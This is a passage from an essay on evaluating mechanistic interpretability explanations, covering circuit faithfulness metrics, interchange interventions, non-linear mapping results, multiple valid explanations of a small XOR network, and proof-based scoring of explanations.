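
The percentages for types are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are of the same type, and an agent that always chose that type would be right 44 per cent of the time. The scores for whole tasks may also overstate how well the agents understood the circuits, since the agents saw examples of inputs and outputs. Anyone who sees the sequence 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 under "x a x x" could guess the task without looking inside the model. The descriptions of individual components are the best evidence, and even the strongest agents got little more than half the available marks for them.

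### Does the circuit reproduce the model's behaviour?

Nobody knows the correct explanation for models that learned their mechanisms in ordinary training, so researchers usually measure how *faithful* a circuit is, meaning how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when they disable the rest of the network.

To test a circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, they let its components process the sentence normally. They replace the signals from everything else with signals from a different sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the apple to John. Let *m* be how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John". Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

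*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, for which they replace everything.

Suppose the intact model favours "Mary" by 3 points. With every component replaced, it favours "John" by 3, so *m*(∅) = −3. If the circuit favours "Mary" by 2.4, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.9. Another circuit might favour "Mary" by 4.2 because it leaves out components that push towards "John". Its faithfulness is 1.2, so it does the task better than the model but is a worse account of the model than the first circuit.

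For this reason, Mueller and colleagues report a distance as well as a measure of performance. They test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and plot *f* against size. The distance is the area between this curve and the line *f* = 1, so 0 is best. Large circuits dominate the result, although people are most likely to understand the small ones. If every circuit with up to 5 per cent of the connections recovered nothing, and every circuit with 10 per cent or more were perfect, the distance would be only about 0.07.

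The distance can also rank methods differently from the test with a known circuit.

| Method | Match with the known circuit (1 is best) | Distance on GPT-2 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each connection's signal and measure the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimate the effects of replacing signals with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Estimate the effects in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

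If we had only the results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, we would choose the method that did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. The comparison is imperfect because the two columns come from different models, and because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the method in the top row, which is slow to run. But the table shows that a method can do very well on faithfulness in one model and fail to find the mechanism in another.

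Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness scores more directly. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size to see which more often gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in ordinary language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model less often in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs.

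Most of these reversals were small. On average, the higher-scoring circuit matched one or two percentage points fewer of the model's answers. The test used 100 prompts per task, so many pairs were nearly tied. Replacing signals with zeros gave more worrying results. In one InterpBench task, altered circuits then scored higher than the known circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons, although they matched about 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers.

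Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replacement signals, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact model. They took 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, the better circuit then got the higher score. The scores therefore depend partly on how researchers disable the rest of the network.

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may not be the one the model relies on. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the model depends on it. Removing the circuit may not reveal that dependence either, because other components may compensate and keep performance from dropping. Similarly, Able's uppercut caused his win in the boxing match, even though he would have won without it.

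### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Another kind of test starts from a guess about the model's algorithm. To add 17 and 25, most people add 7 and 5, write down 2 and carry 1. To find out whether a language model does the same, researchers look for the part of its internal state that represents the carried 1. They replace that part with the corresponding part from when the model adds 30 and 47, which involves no carrying. If the guess is right and they have found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

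*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm. If they agree after 65 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.65.

The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the model if the two agree under every allowed intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this criterion is all or nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. The accuracy score lets researchers call an algorithm an approximate abstraction of a model, but a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that someone has found 65 per cent of the correct explanation.

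Mueller and colleagues tested several methods in this way. For multiple-choice questions, they proposed that models first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. The best method scored 91 to 100 per cent for the position in its best layer, depending on the model. For carrying the 1 in addition problems, no method scored above 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results in Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance.

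A low score can mean that the model doesn't carry the 1, or that it does but researchers looked for this in the wrong place or in the wrong way. Mueller and colleagues allow for both. Most of their methods rely on the assumption that a model stores each variable *linearly*, roughly as a direction in the space of its internal states. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which one team got much better scores with more flexible, non-linear mappings. But more flexible mappings also make it easier to find variables that the model doesn't store.

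### How flexible can the mapping be?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly fits every network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input;
- in every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
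- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The result holds because a complicated enough mapping can itself run the algorithm that the explanation attributes to the network. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, the mapping can recover the input and compute the algorithm's answer. If every output is also reachable, the mapping can then select an internal state that makes the network produce that answer.

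In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues also dropped the last assumption. They tested an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm scored 100 per cent on sentences they had not used to find the mapping. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network uses an algorithm unless we limit the mappings.

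With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. This suggests testing the same kind of mapping on an untrained network as a check, to see how much better the trained one does. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler mappings were enough as training went on. But they see no principled way to trade a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy, so we can't say whether a simple mapping that scores 80 per cent is better than a complicated one that scores 95.

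Limiting the mappings to linear ones can also miss non-linear representations, which researchers have found in small recurrent networks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, but that may be because most people look for linear ones. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings still give false results by linking causally unrelated features. In one example, the mapping made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject determined whether the verb was singular or plural.

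The difficulty resembles Miller's objection to counting mistakes about the weather, which was that the forecast closest to the truth depends on which words we treat as basic. Similarly, which algorithm fits a network depends on which features of its internal states we treat as real.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even with strict limits on the mapping, several explanations can get perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search for all of its circuits.

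They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tried starting instead from two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

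We can see how this happens by considering two ways to compute "exclusive or" from inputs A and B:

- (A or B) and not (A and B);
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The two formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different steps. If both inputs are true, both bracketed steps are true in the first formula and false in the second.

A single neuron can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.3 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7. Our interpretation of the other neurons has to fit the threshold we choose, but often more than one threshold works.

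The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. Large language models might be different, since they have to use their components for many tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative explanations in real models and found them common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

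Khalifa's ideal allows many correct explanations of the same thing, since the explanatory nexus contains all of them, and this helps with some of the cases. If one group of neurons computes the first formula and another computes the second, both explanations may correctly describe part of the network, much as a full account of Able's win mentions both the uppercut and the fix. They conflict only if each is taken as a complete explanation. But a single neuron can't be both just an OR gate and just an AND gate. The better explanation is that it roughly counts how many inputs are true, which neither reading captures.

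Méloux and colleagues discuss other replies, including that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. This fits Khalifa's original proposal, because two explanations that give people the same true answers would be equally close to the ideal. But this reply doesn't help someone who wants to intervene on the steps where the explanations differ.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for the whole network, with a justification for whatever it leaves out. *Position* (2026) proposes the weaker requirement that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Someone who replaces signals to locate a circuit, for example, assumes that the circuit includes every causal pathway and that the replacement doesn't activate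 a dormant one.

### What makes an explanation of a model good?

Some philosophical work on interpretability tries to say what kind of explanation researchers are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give four conditions:

- *Model-level:* it explains the model, not the world or the way people use the model.
- *Ontic:* it describes things that are really in the network, and isn't just a story that people find satisfying.
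- *Causal-mechanistic:* it shows how each step leads to the next.
- *Falsifiable:* experiments could show that it is wrong.

These conditions exclude the explanation of diabetes by blood tests because it isn't about the model. They also give a reason to reject a mapping that runs the algorithm itself, since the steps it describes aren't in the network. But both formulas for "exclusive or" can meet all four conditions.

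A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), covers what makes one qualifying explanation better than another, and compares interpretability methods by the virtues of the explanations they produce. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do. Someone who only wants to make crude changes to a model's behaviour needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance. If so, there may be no single ranking of methods, for the same reason that Baumberger doubted there was a single way to weigh accuracy against ease of grasp.

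Like Wilkenfeld, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures an explanation by the length of its description, and it tries to separate the part of that length that depends on the person from the part that doesn't. The length needed to describe the model's structure is the same for everybody, while the length needed to interpret the components depends on who is interpreting them. A method could do well on the objective part and still leave a particular reader with a lot of work.

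### Scoring explanations by proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers, then used explanations of how the models work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Better explanations allow shorter proofs and bounds closer to a model's actual accuracy.

Suppose such a model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. We could learn its exact accuracy by running it on all of them, but this would take a long time and require no understanding. If we discover that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, we might be able to check that it attends more to the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and use this to prove something about all 16.8 million inputs.

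The short proof usually guarantees less. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the short proof may show only that it is right at least 60 per cent of the time, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues use the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy to grade how faithful an explanation is.

This approach doesn't require anyone to know the correct explanation in advance. It also covers every input, whereas an average faithfulness score can hide failures on individual inputs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out. But it still gives two numbers, the guarantee and the length of the proof. We can't rank an explanation that guarantees 60 per cent in 4,096 steps against one that guarantees 80 per cent in 100,000 steps unless we decide how to weigh a shorter proof against a stronger guarantee. Two incompatible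 explanations could also, in principle, support equally good proofs.

The main limitation is practical. In the 2024 experiments, small errors added up across the steps of a proof and weakened the guarantee, even though the models had only one layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

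### What does a person learn from it?

None of these scores measures whether a method's output brings a person closer to understanding the model. The published circuit for the sentence about Mary and John has 963 connections in the version Geng and colleagues tested. Someone who memorised them all would be like Vera with the clockmaker's explanation, unless they also knew what the components did and could use that knowledge. Similarly, a computer can check a compact proof that nobody understands.

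We could test people directly by giving one group the output of one method, another group the output of a rival, and a third group only examples of the model's behaviour. We would then ask all three groups what the model would do with new inputs, or if we changed one of its components. We can usually find the right answers by making the change and running the model, whereas for a clock or a disease they can be very hard to find. We can therefore find out which group gives more correct answers without knowing the correct explanation of the model.

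The result would still depend on the questions. If we asked only what the network outputs for new inputs, people who had read either formula for "exclusive or" would answer correctly, even if the network used the other one. To distinguish the formulas, we would have to ask what happens when a particular neuron changes, and we can use the answer to test a step in the formula only if we have mapped that step to the right neuron.
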